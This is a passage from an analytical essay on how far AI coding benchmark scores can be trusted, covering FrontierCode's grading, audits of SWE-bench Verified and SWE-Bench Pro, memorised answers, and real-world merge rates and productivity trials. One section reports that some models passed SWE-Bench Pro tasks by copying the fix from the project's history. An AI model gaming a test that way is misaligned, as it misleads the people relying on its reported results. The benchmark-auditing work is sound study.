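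The extra blockers alone should lower every model's score. If the blockers were all equally hard and independent, and we treat scores as pass rates, they would lower Opus 5.5's score from 54.6% to about 42% and Kimi K3's from 44.2% to about 31%. Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than that, so the stricter grading could account for its whole drop. Kimi K3 and SWE-2 each fell about twice as far as the calculation predicts. Something else about the new tasks must be harder for the trailing models, perhaps their size or how much they leave unspecified.

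The table does not include the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days later, but neither seems to have a published FrontierCode score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, so the best available model may well score higher than 45.5%.

### Thoroughness

Many of the new requirements concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, one of the types into which it sorted its grading criteria. These criteria enforce conditions for correctness that the prompt doesn't mention but that an agent could work out from the instructions and the existing code. Cognition uses them to catch patches that address the request superficially but leave or introduce a serious fault.

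The seaborn patch that Yu and colleagues found in SWE-bench would be a good candidate. It stopped with an error when a value was missing from x alone. Nobody had specified that the patch should handle gaps in only one column, but that shouldn't have needed saying.

Failures like this are much harder to dismiss as a matter of taste than Opus 4.8's handling of `LOG_WARNING()`, which printed exactly what the user wanted. When models lose marks on thoroughness, their patches don't fully work. The overall scores don't show how often this happens, because a patch with a security hole and a patch in the wrong file both get zero.

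Cognition argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications and now struggle mainly with what users leave out. Its own figures only partly support this. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, its example of a benchmark with fully specified tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9%, SWE-2 27.3% and Kimi K3 21.5%. SWE-2 and Kimi K3 do badly even on these tasks, so their large drops on FrontierCode 2.0 may have as much to do with difficult tasks in general as with unstated requirements.

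Running the FrontierCode tasks twice, once as they are and once with the implied requirements written into the prompt, could show how many failures come from leaving those requirements unstated. If scores rose a lot, developers could avoid many of these failures by writing fuller instructions, but if scores hardly moved, the models would be failing even when told what was required.

### Reporting each model at its best setting

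Most of these models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before and during the work. Cognition tests each model at every available level and reports the result from the level with the highest average.

Readers of the launch post raised two objections to this. The first is that the models use different amounts of computation. One company's "medium" setting may use several times as much as another's, and a model can rank higher by using more text. By one reader's account of the launch charts, GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% at its extra-high setting using about 21,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), while Opus 4.8 scored 49.9% at its maximum setting using about 75,000. The reader guessed that GPT-5.5 would overtake Opus if it could use as many tokens on repeated attempts. Nobody seems to have tried this, and extra attempts help only if there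 is a way to tell which patch is good.

Lu and colleagues had themselves made a similar point, noting that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens and offered better value. Wang replied that the charts after the first one break the results down by effort, tokens and cost. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about cost, though most people will remember the first chart. For version 2.0, Cognition also plots score against the average price of an attempt. It names Opus 5.5 as the best choice at the expensive end and Luna, Haiku and Sol at the cheap end, and calls GPT-6.1 Sol especially good value.

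The second objection is that Cognition reports each model's score at its best effort level, which favors models with several levels over those with only one. Even if a model's five levels are equally good, one will score highest by chance. With a standard error of 2.2 points at each level, that score would on average be about 2.6 points too high. Wang answered that he had charted everything and found no meaningful effect on the rankings, but he gave no figures and summed up his reply as "trust me bro".

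A bias of that size couldn't have produced the 17-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 on version 2.0. But it's about as large as the 2.7-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the order of the top two is much less certain than their lead over Grok 4.7.

Scores also sometimes fell when effort rose. One reader noticed that Opus 4.8 scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium, presumably on Diamond. Chance could explain this drop, because with 50 tasks and five attempts at each, the standard error on the difference could be as high as 2.3 points, which is the size of the drop. Extra effort might also lower scores, for instance if an agent that works longer changes more files and breaks a scope limit.

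The launch charts had no error bars. When someone asked why, Wang said that each task has 20 to 40 criteria and that reasonable confidence intervals would take 50 or more runs. The number of criteria helps much less than it appears to, because a patch that fails one blocker gets no credit for the criteria it meets. More runs would help, but they can't make up for having only 50 tasks. If we treat Diamond as a sample of hard maintenance work, the standard error on Opus 4.8's 13.4% could be as large as 4.8 points.

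### Different harnesses

Cognition runs different models in different harnesses, which Epoch AI says include Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin. At launch, according to Wang, models generally ran in their own company's harness, so GPT models used OpenAI's Codex and Opus used Anthropic's Claude Code.

The harness a model runs in can affect its score a good deal. On SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety found that GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in a plain harness that offers only shell commands. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 and 4% for the newer GPT-5.4.

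Wang thinks people overstate how much a model benefits from running in its own company's harness, and says Cognition has seen models do better in another company's. The Center for AI Safety's results partly support him. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 in the Center's plain harness, above the 53.4 Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5 scored almost exactly what Anthropic had reported. The small gap for GPT-5.4 may also mean that newer models depend less on familiar tools, though one model is weak evidence.

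The mixed harnesses help a developer choosing between Codex and Claude Code, because each score describes the product they would use. But they also make it hard to credit a score to the model alone, since the software around the model could easily account for a difference of two or three points on FrontierCode.

### Private tasks and a commercial owner

Because the tasks are private, Cognition is the only public source of results. At launch Wang said he hoped to have an outside evaluation company run the benchmark on its own systems. Epoch AI's page for version 1.1 still takes its numbers from Cognition's leaderboard. A lab that thought Cognition had treated it unfairly could use its access to check its own score, but academics and customers can't check the results.

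The secrecy matters more because Cognition also advertises its own models by their FrontierCode scores. Outsiders have to take its word that the people who train SWE-2 don't use the tasks, or tasks written to resemble them.

The published scores allow a partial check on whether Cognition trained SWE-2 to do well on FrontierCode in particular. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and this raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 by 5.8 points. On the three other coding benchmarks in Cognition's announcement, the gains were between 4.5 and 5.8 points. If Cognition had trained for its own test, we would expect a noticeably larger gain there, but the gains are similar.

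The version 2.0 results also suggest that SWE-2 had not merely learned the old tasks. SWE-2 and Kimi K3 both scored 26 points lower on the new tasks, and SWE-2 led by 6.2 points, slightly more than before. If SWE-2 had merely learned the old tasks, it should have lost its lead when they changed. This doesn't rule out a subtler advantage, since Cognition oversaw the criteria for both versions and may train its models towards the same idea of good code.

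Cognition also published results that were unfavorable to its own models. In September, its SWE-2 scored close to the best models at a fraction of the price. Seven weeks later, SWE-2 had about half of Opus 5.5's score in Cognition's table, and Cognition didn't mention it in its summary of the best-value models on version 2.0. Readers had already noticed in June that an earlier Cognition model, SWE-1.6, did very badly.

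Cognition also has ties to the companies it ranks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional article from July, features Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's creators. It reports that Alberti has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, and that Fable 5 is the first he would trust to run overnight. Claude models led FrontierCode at launch and in October. In September, however, Cognition ranked GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1, as did the three other benchmarks in its announcement except Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is some evidence against favouritism. Having an independent group run the private tasks would be a better test than these comparisons.

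## How often the graders themselves are wrong

SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode all use automated graders, and a grader can make two kinds of mistake.

| | Patch should pass | Patch should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts it | Correct verdict | False positive |
| Grader rejects it | False negative | Correct verdict |

If a patch should pass only when a maintainer would merge it, METR's result implies that about half of the passes on SWE-bench Verified are false positives. Most audits of graders check only whether the patch does what the issue requested. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of passes are false positives by that lower standard. False negatives are more common than METR's small check suggests.

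### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

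The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Models often fail tasks whose tests reject correct answers, so the sample was bound to contain many bad tests. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. The full number could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can hardly be impossible to pass, but some may be too easy to pass, which OpenAI couldn't have discovered by auditing only tasks that o3 failed.

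In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue didn't mention. One of these comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the project's test file imports that function by name. If an agent's patch draws the diagrams correctly but has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any of the file's tests.

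This task got past both SWE-bench's original filter for unguessable function names and the later screening by developers.

In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. In one SymPy task, the model must fix a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic but misses zero as a solution. The pull request behind the task fixed three separate issues with that function, and its tests cover all three, but the model gets the text of only one. OpenAI often saw models fix that issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

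### Answers that models had already seen

A model can also pass because it saw the task or its solution in training, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench's issues, fixes and tests have been public for years, and Brand and Denain rate its contamination risk as high.

OpenAI noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these tasks GPT-5.2 solved from memory, and the model may have guessed some of the missing details.

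To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out details. A second model rated how much the model being questioned revealed beyond what it had been told, and for the worst cases another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models questioned could reproduce the golden patch or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks.

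OpenAI published one example for each model, and Gemini's is the most convincing. Given only the ID number of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break, Gemini produced the right file, line numbers and both changed lines.

GPT-5.2 got a short hint about a different Django task, on logins without a username. It recalled the exact condition that the human fix added, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned. OpenAI describes the result as the exact golden patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early, before Django looks for the username under other names. That placement would probably break logins on sites that identify people by email address.

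Claude Opus 4.5 recited, word for word, several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy and the comment above them. But the golden patch for that task only deletes those lines. A model receives them in the codebase at the start, so remembering them gives it little advantage. Remembering that the project's solution was to delete them would help more, but GPT-5 had more or less revealed that in its question.

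These examples show that the models had memorised some of the material, but not how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the 500 tasks was badly contaminated. It says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they were trained on, because the training gave them unstated details that the tests require.

Contamination could also affect METR's result. An agent that has memorized the human fix is more likely to write a patch that passes the tests and that a maintainer would merge. Maintainers might therefore accept a smaller share of agents' patches on new issues than they did in METR's study.

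Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to reduce this risk. Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, expecting AI companies to avoid training on them. These licences generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. They also took 276 tasks from the private code of startups. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, and GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. The models could have scored lower on the private tasks because they had memorised public code or because the private code was harder.

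When OpenAI tried its questioning method on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a whole golden patch, so it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The AI companies soon added warnings to their scores on that benchmark too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites two examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement in April 2026 included a note about evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic reported in a footnote that its screens had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

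### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's recommendation lasted less than five months. On 8 July 2026, in the same week that it released its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sets out how it reached that figure:

1. An automated filter went through the prompts, the tests and models' attempts at the tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
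2. AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a careful programmer could fill. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the prompt, the tests and the golden patch before looking at the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

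The flaws were mostly of four kinds:

- Some tests were too strict and required details that the prompt didn't give.
- Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Some prompts were misleading. In a task from the Open Library project, the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.
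- Some tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass.

The first three cause false negatives, and the last causes false positives. Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent the first two with fuller instructions, and they also had people check the tests. OpenAI says so many flaws remain because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution, and because much of what the developers agreed on may be buried in a long discussion.

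The audit had no equivalent of METR's golden baseline. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so we don't know how many ordinary tasks they would also have called broken, or how many of the 445 tasks that the filter cleared are broken. The filter used failed attempts, among other things, so it was probably better at finding tests that reject good patches than tests that accept bad ones.

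OpenAI also had something to gain from the benchmark's decline. In June the firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents and replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Still, the audit is probably broadly sound, because anyone can check a mismatch like the one in the Open Library task, and OpenAI had itself endorsed the benchmark.

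OpenAI's findings would be easier to trust if outsiders could see which tasks it rejected, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings without labels for individual tasks.

Scale AI doesn't seem to have replied publicly. In October, its benchmark page still described the human checks on the tests and didn't mention the audit. Scale had found some faults itself earlier in the year, and in February Deng and colleagues removed some outdated tests, such as ones that required the year to be 2025, and others they had never meant to include.

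### Which way the errors push a score

Tests that reject good patches lower a model's score, while weak tests and memorised answers raise it. Datacurve has estimated both kinds of grading error, rejecting correct patches and accepting wrong ones, for SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had 10 combinations of model and settings attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's grader had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones.

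If those rates hold in general, a model that truly solves a share c of the tasks will get a score of:

score = 0.76c + 0.085(1 − c)

A model that solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, one that solves 60% would score 49%, and one that solves all of them would score 76%. The errors cancel out at about 26%, so the score is too high for models that solve less than that and too low for models that solve more.

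The best reported score on the public tasks, however, was 80.3%. That model must have passed some tests that reject correct patches, or Datacurve's 24% is too high for the whole benchmark, or both. Datacurve's 900 attempts cover only 30 tasks, so a few bad tasks could have raised the rate a lot, and a lenient judge would have counted some wrong patches as correct. Datacurve was also comparing SWE-Bench Pro with its own product, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%.

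There is little outside evidence on DeepSWE. *Auditing DeepSWE* tested the claim that its 113 tasks are original, but it checked only one task and found the claim correct for that one.

OpenAI's audit leads to a similar puzzle. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the agents' review left only 531 sound tasks and the engineers' review left 482. Even if the model solved every sound task, it also passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the agents put only about 30 tasks in that category and the engineers about 69. That leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks whose main flaw should have made a good patch fail.

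A model might have passed these tasks by guessing what the tests required from the conventions of the surrounding code, remembering the fix from training, or looking it up. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied the solution from the project's history, a loophole that Center for AI Safety researchers had also documented and patched in their own setup. With the labels for individual tasks, other researchers could at least find out which models did suspiciously well on the broken ones.

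Scores also rose more slowly than OpenAI's figures suggest. OpenAI describes a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the 23.3% was GPT-5's score in Scale's first results. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the later leaderboard from Deng and colleagues, after they loosened the limits on cost and number of turns.

### Why METR found so few false negatives

METR's maintainers checked 31 patches that had failed the grader and found a wrongly rejected patch for only 3.7% of the issues. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that at least 16.4% of the tasks are flawed.

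Much of the difference comes from the use of different standards. OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject a patch that works, and METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a patch that the tests had rejected. Maintainers accepted only about 37% of the patches that had passed. If they accepted the same share of working patches that had failed, a merge rate of 3.7% among failed patches would mean that about 10% of them worked.

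A flawed task also doesn't always produce a false negative. If an agent's patch for the pylint issue lacks `get_annotation` and also draws the diagrams incorrectly, the grader correctly rejects it, though for the wrong reason. The three tasks OpenAI uses to illustrate unstated requirements come from pylint, SymPy and Django, and METR had no maintainers from those projects. METR's sample was also small and not random.

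The age of the models also matters, because newer models fail fewer tasks and flawed tasks can make up a larger share of their failures. The agents in METR's study failed about 44% of their attempts. Even if they failed all 82 flawed tasks, those would account for only 37% of their failures, and some of their patches for those tasks were probably wrong anyway. A model that scores 80.9% fails only 19.1% of the tasks, so flawed tasks could account for most of its failures. METR was probably right that false negatives made little difference to its own results, but the same assumption would be risky for a newer model.

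### Cognition's claim of 81%

Cognition says FrontierCode makes far fewer grading mistakes than older benchmarks, but its launch post makes two different claims. In the introduction, Lu and colleagues claim an "81% lower false positive rate compared to SWE-Bench Pro". Further down, they write that FrontierCode produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". The second claim is broader, because misclassification errors also include false negatives and the comparison covers more than one benchmark.

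The difference is large. Suppose a grader checks 500 correct patches and 500 wrong ones, and makes mistakes at the rates Datacurve reported for SWE-Bench Pro.

| | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Datacurve's rates | 43 | 120 | 163 |
| False positive rate 81% lower, nothing else changed | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| 81% fewer errors of both kinds | depends on the mix | depends on the mix | 31 |

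An 81% lower false positive rate would by itself remove only about a fifth of the errors. Both of Cognition's claims could be true if false negatives also fell by about 81%, but it seems more likely that the claims are two descriptions of the same result.

Lu and colleagues chart each benchmark's false positive and false negative rates but don't state them in the text. They say only that the result comes from analysing agent trajectories, the records of what agents did on each task. They don't say how many trajectories they analysed, which models produced them, or whether maintainers, Cognition's staff or a language model decided which patches were correct. Without the absolute rates, the 81% reduction could be a drop from 10% to 1.9% or from 1% to 0.19%.

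The rate's denominator is also unclear. If it's a share of all attempts, a harder benchmark will have fewer false positives because fewer patches pass. On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks at launch, the best model probably passed about 14% of the time, so false positives couldn't have exceeded about 14% of its attempts even if every pass had been a mistake.

A grader can achieve a low false positive rate just by being strict, and one that rejects everything has no false positives. A wrong patch that passes one of FrontierCode's blockers will often fail another, but each blocker is also another chance to reject a good patch. The false negative rate is therefore at least as important for judging FrontierCode, and the 81% in the introduction doesn't cover it.

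Even with all the numbers, it would be unclear what counts as correct. Lu and colleagues define a false negative as a penalty for a correct solution, and give overly specific tests as an example. Claude Opus 4.8's patch for the jsonschema task printed exactly the right warnings but got zero because of how the code was written. That was a false negative if "correct" means that the code works, but the zero may have been right if it means that a maintainer would merge the patch. The best judge of whether a maintainer would merge it is a maintainer who didn't write the criteria, and Lu and colleagues don't say that they used one.

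FrontierCode's grader probably does make fewer mistakes than SWE-Bench Pro's. Cognition's quality control looked for both kinds of error, and OpenAI's audit suggests that SWE-Bench Pro's grader makes many mistakes. But outsiders can't check FrontierCode's verdicts because the tasks are private, and none of the companies with access seems to have published a check.

The 81% figure also applies to the benchmark as it was in June. Version 2.0 has different tasks and more blockers, so its error rates may differ.

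## What a coding score does and does not tell you

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model's patches passed the tests on 400 of 500 tasks. METR's data don't support halving that score to estimate how often a model released in 2026 would write a mergeable patch. The resulting estimate of 40% could still turn out to be about right for a particular model.

### Why halving the score is unsound

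The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025 and passed the grader on 66% of the tasks, so any estimate for a model that scores 80% is an extrapolation. If maintainers still accept 55% of passing patches, as they did in the study after adjustment, they would accept that model's patches on 44% of tasks. If the gap between the grader's pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate stays at 24 percentage points, they would accept its patches on 56%. METR's estimate of the trend falls between these two assumptions and is too noisy to show which is more accurate.

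METR reports that the ratio of maintainers' merge rate to the grader's pass rate also varied between models, from roughly a third to a half before adjustment. For a score of 80%, that gives a merge rate of 27% to 40%, or 39% to 59% after dividing by the 68% for human patches. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-5's score alone how badly it would do with maintainers, and the gap between the two rates varied a lot between projects.

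These figures all describe a single attempt without feedback. If an agent could fix all the near misses after one round of comments, its unadjusted acceptance rate would rise from 37% to 57%. Better instructions might raise it further. But METR's maintainers waived the usual requirement for tests, and a team that requires them, or whose issues are larger than SWE-bench's, would probably accept fewer patches.

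### Ranking models, estimating work and forecasting

People use coding scores to rank models, to estimate how much work a model can do unaided, and to forecast progress. METR's evidence gives the most reason to doubt the estimates of unaided work.

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides, decides the model can handle a bug-triage rotation, and reorganises a team around it. The score measures the share of benchmark tasks whose tests pass, but the director reads it as the share of the team's bugs that no longer need an engineer. This would be a mistake even if every passing patch were mergeable, because SWE-bench only includes issues that a project accepted and fixed. Triage also includes working out which reports describe real bugs and which are worth fixing.

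Rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves, because a similar reduction in every score doesn't change the models' order. GPT-5 was the only clear exception among METR's five models. A fair ranking also requires testing the models under similar conditions. In February 2026, the SWE-bench leaderboard published a full run of current models using one simple agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed it because the results didn't come from the labs themselves.

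Forecasters need to know whether the gap is stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's two time horizons, 50 minutes by the grader's standard and eight minutes by the maintainers', are about 2.6 doublings apart. If horizons double every three to six months, as Joel Becker has argued, and both grow at the same rate, maintainers' results lag the grader's by about eight to 16 months, which a forecaster could allow for. If merge rates are improving more slowly than grader scores, the lag will keep growing, but METR's evidence for that is weak.

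### Merge rates in real projects

Projects merge agents' pull requests much more often than METR's study might suggest. Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *VeeReview* (2026) reports 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories in AIDev. A later version of the dataset has 2.7 million pull requests.

The merge rate depends heavily on the sample. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests. In repositories with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that projects merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests, or 61%. Bug fixes, which are closest to SWE-bench's tasks, may do worse. *VeeReview* cites a study of AIDev that found projects rejected 46.4% of agents' fixes. This is close to METR's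 "roughly half", but it covers all the fixes agents submitted, including any that failed the project's tests.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it has a human baseline. The researchers searched GitHub for pull requests from early 2025 labeled "Generated with Claude Code" and matched each with a human-written one by the same developer in the same project. Projects merged 83.8% of the 567 Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones.

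Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the human ones went in with only the original commit, and the rest were revised first. Multiplying these shares by the merge rates shows that projects merged about 46% of all Claude Code's pull requests as first submitted, compared with 53% of the human ones. So human work often needs changes too, and the gap between agents and humans here is far smaller than the one METR found.

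Overall merge rates can also mislead. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests, opened by May 2026, that changed the files projects use to set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests in which an agent's involvement showed only in the commits, against 78.9% of human pull requests. Within the same repository, however, these agent pull requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely than human ones to be merged. Their overall rate is higher apparently because agents do more of their work in repositories that merge nearly everything. Pull requests that openly disclosed an agent's involvement were 8.4 points less likely to be merged than human ones making the same type of change in the same repository.

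### Why real merge rates are higher than METR's

Before adjustment, METR's maintainers accepted about 21% of all attempts, if those that failed the tests count as rejections. The 83.8% acceptance rate that Watanabe and colleagues found is four times as high, mostly because developers do a lot of work between an agent's first attempt and a merge.

Developers choose which tasks to give coding agents. Watanabe and colleagues found that 18.8% of a sample of merged Claude Code pull requests involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. Documentation and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) were also more common in the Claude Code pull requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) finds that projects accept documentation and other maintenance work more often than functional changes.

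Developers also decide what to submit. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that many agent pull requests come from the account of someone who often works in the repository. Such a person can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, which keeps it out of the statistics. This may partly explain why *A Task-Level Evaluation* reports an acceptance rate of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. Codex lets its user inspect a finished patch before opening a pull request, while Copilot's agent opens a draft when it starts work, so abandoned attempts lower its acceptance rate.

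People and agents revise the patch after submission. Among the Claude Code pull requests that needed revision, 47.7% had bug fixes, 29.0% had documentation changes and 23.4% had code style changes. METR's reviewers found much the same faults, but in these pull requests somebody fixed them and the project then merged the result.

Review can also be light, and in many small projects nobody reviews patches the way METR paid its maintainers to. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examines merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories, where the median repository had three stars and three contributors. The median agent-supported pull request took 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 9.7 hours for human ones.

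A merge isn't proof of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 fixes that agents claimed would make software faster or more efficient. The acceptance rate ranged from 33% to 84%, depending on how often the repository had merged other agent pull requests. The description, tests and measurements that came with a fix made no detectable difference to whether it was accepted. When the researchers reran 30 merged fixes, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, three achieved a smaller one, and nine showed no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

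Rejection is a poor measure of quality too. Of the 92 Claude Code pull requests that projects turned down, 59 had no explanation. When there was an explanation, it was usually that the team had solved the problem another way or that the developer had opened the pull request only to run automated checks. Only four were recorded as rejected for a technical fault.

Unlike METR's study, real merge rates measure how often a developer working with an agent produces something a project accepts, which is probably what most buyers care about. But they don't measure how much of the developer's time it took.

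### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR measured how AI tools affect the time developers take to complete issues in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real issues in large projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. For each issue, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

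The result is now out of date. METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The true speedup was probably larger, because developers who relied on AI were reluctant to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and had trouble measuring time when developers ran several agents at once. It considers its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer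 productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's account, although the reanalysis also lacks the tasks that developers held back.

Survey estimates are much higher. In a May 2026 survey, the median estimates were a 1.4- to twofold increase in the value of respondents' work and a threefold increase in their speed (METR, 2026). Developers in the first trial thought they had sped up when they hadn't, so it's hard to take such answers at face value. METR's staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

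### How much of the slowdown the merge gap explains

When METR ran the first trial, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, so the slowdown it found surprised many people. METR says the gap between the grader and maintainers perhaps makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising", which seems suitably modest.

Some details of the trial do fit. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects, which is also a likely cause of unmergeable patches. But they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Without that time, a task that took 19% longer with AI would still take about 8% longer.

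An unmergeable patch can also save time. METR roughly estimated in August 2025 that repairing an agent's patch would take about half as long as the original developers took to do the whole task, so starting from the agent's patch should have made developers faster. The merge gap can explain why AI helped less than its benchmark scores suggested, but a slowdown must have other causes, such as time developers spent writing prompts, waiting, and reading suggestions they then discarded. Developers who overestimated how much AI was helping would also have kept using it even when it wasn't helping.

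Other researchers try to estimate productivity from merged code. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Kwa works at METR but is giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues dispute. Epoch AI has three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's Codex repository. It finds a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work.

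Both methods avoid relying on a benchmark's tests, but they may overstate output if agents write more code than a job needs.

### If AI also maintains the code

Some of the maintainers' objections may stop mattering if agents, rather than people, have to work on the code later.

*Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of over a million lines of code, which a team of three to seven engineers built in five months without writing any by hand. According to *All insights*, a set of notes that quotes the article, the code "does not always match human stylistic preferences", but the team accepts this as long as the code is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents.

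That claim is narrower than saying quality no longer matters, because the team replaced some human standards with standards that a program could check. It used custom linters to enforce strict rules about dependencies between parts of the program, and had agents regularly clean up code that broke the team's principles. Early progress was slow, which OpenAI's *Harness engineering* attributes to the agents' lack of tools and structure. An established project with years of unwritten conventions couldn't make that change quickly, and a company's account of its own success is limited evidence.

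The usual reply is that bad code costs more in the long run, whoever maintains it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks:

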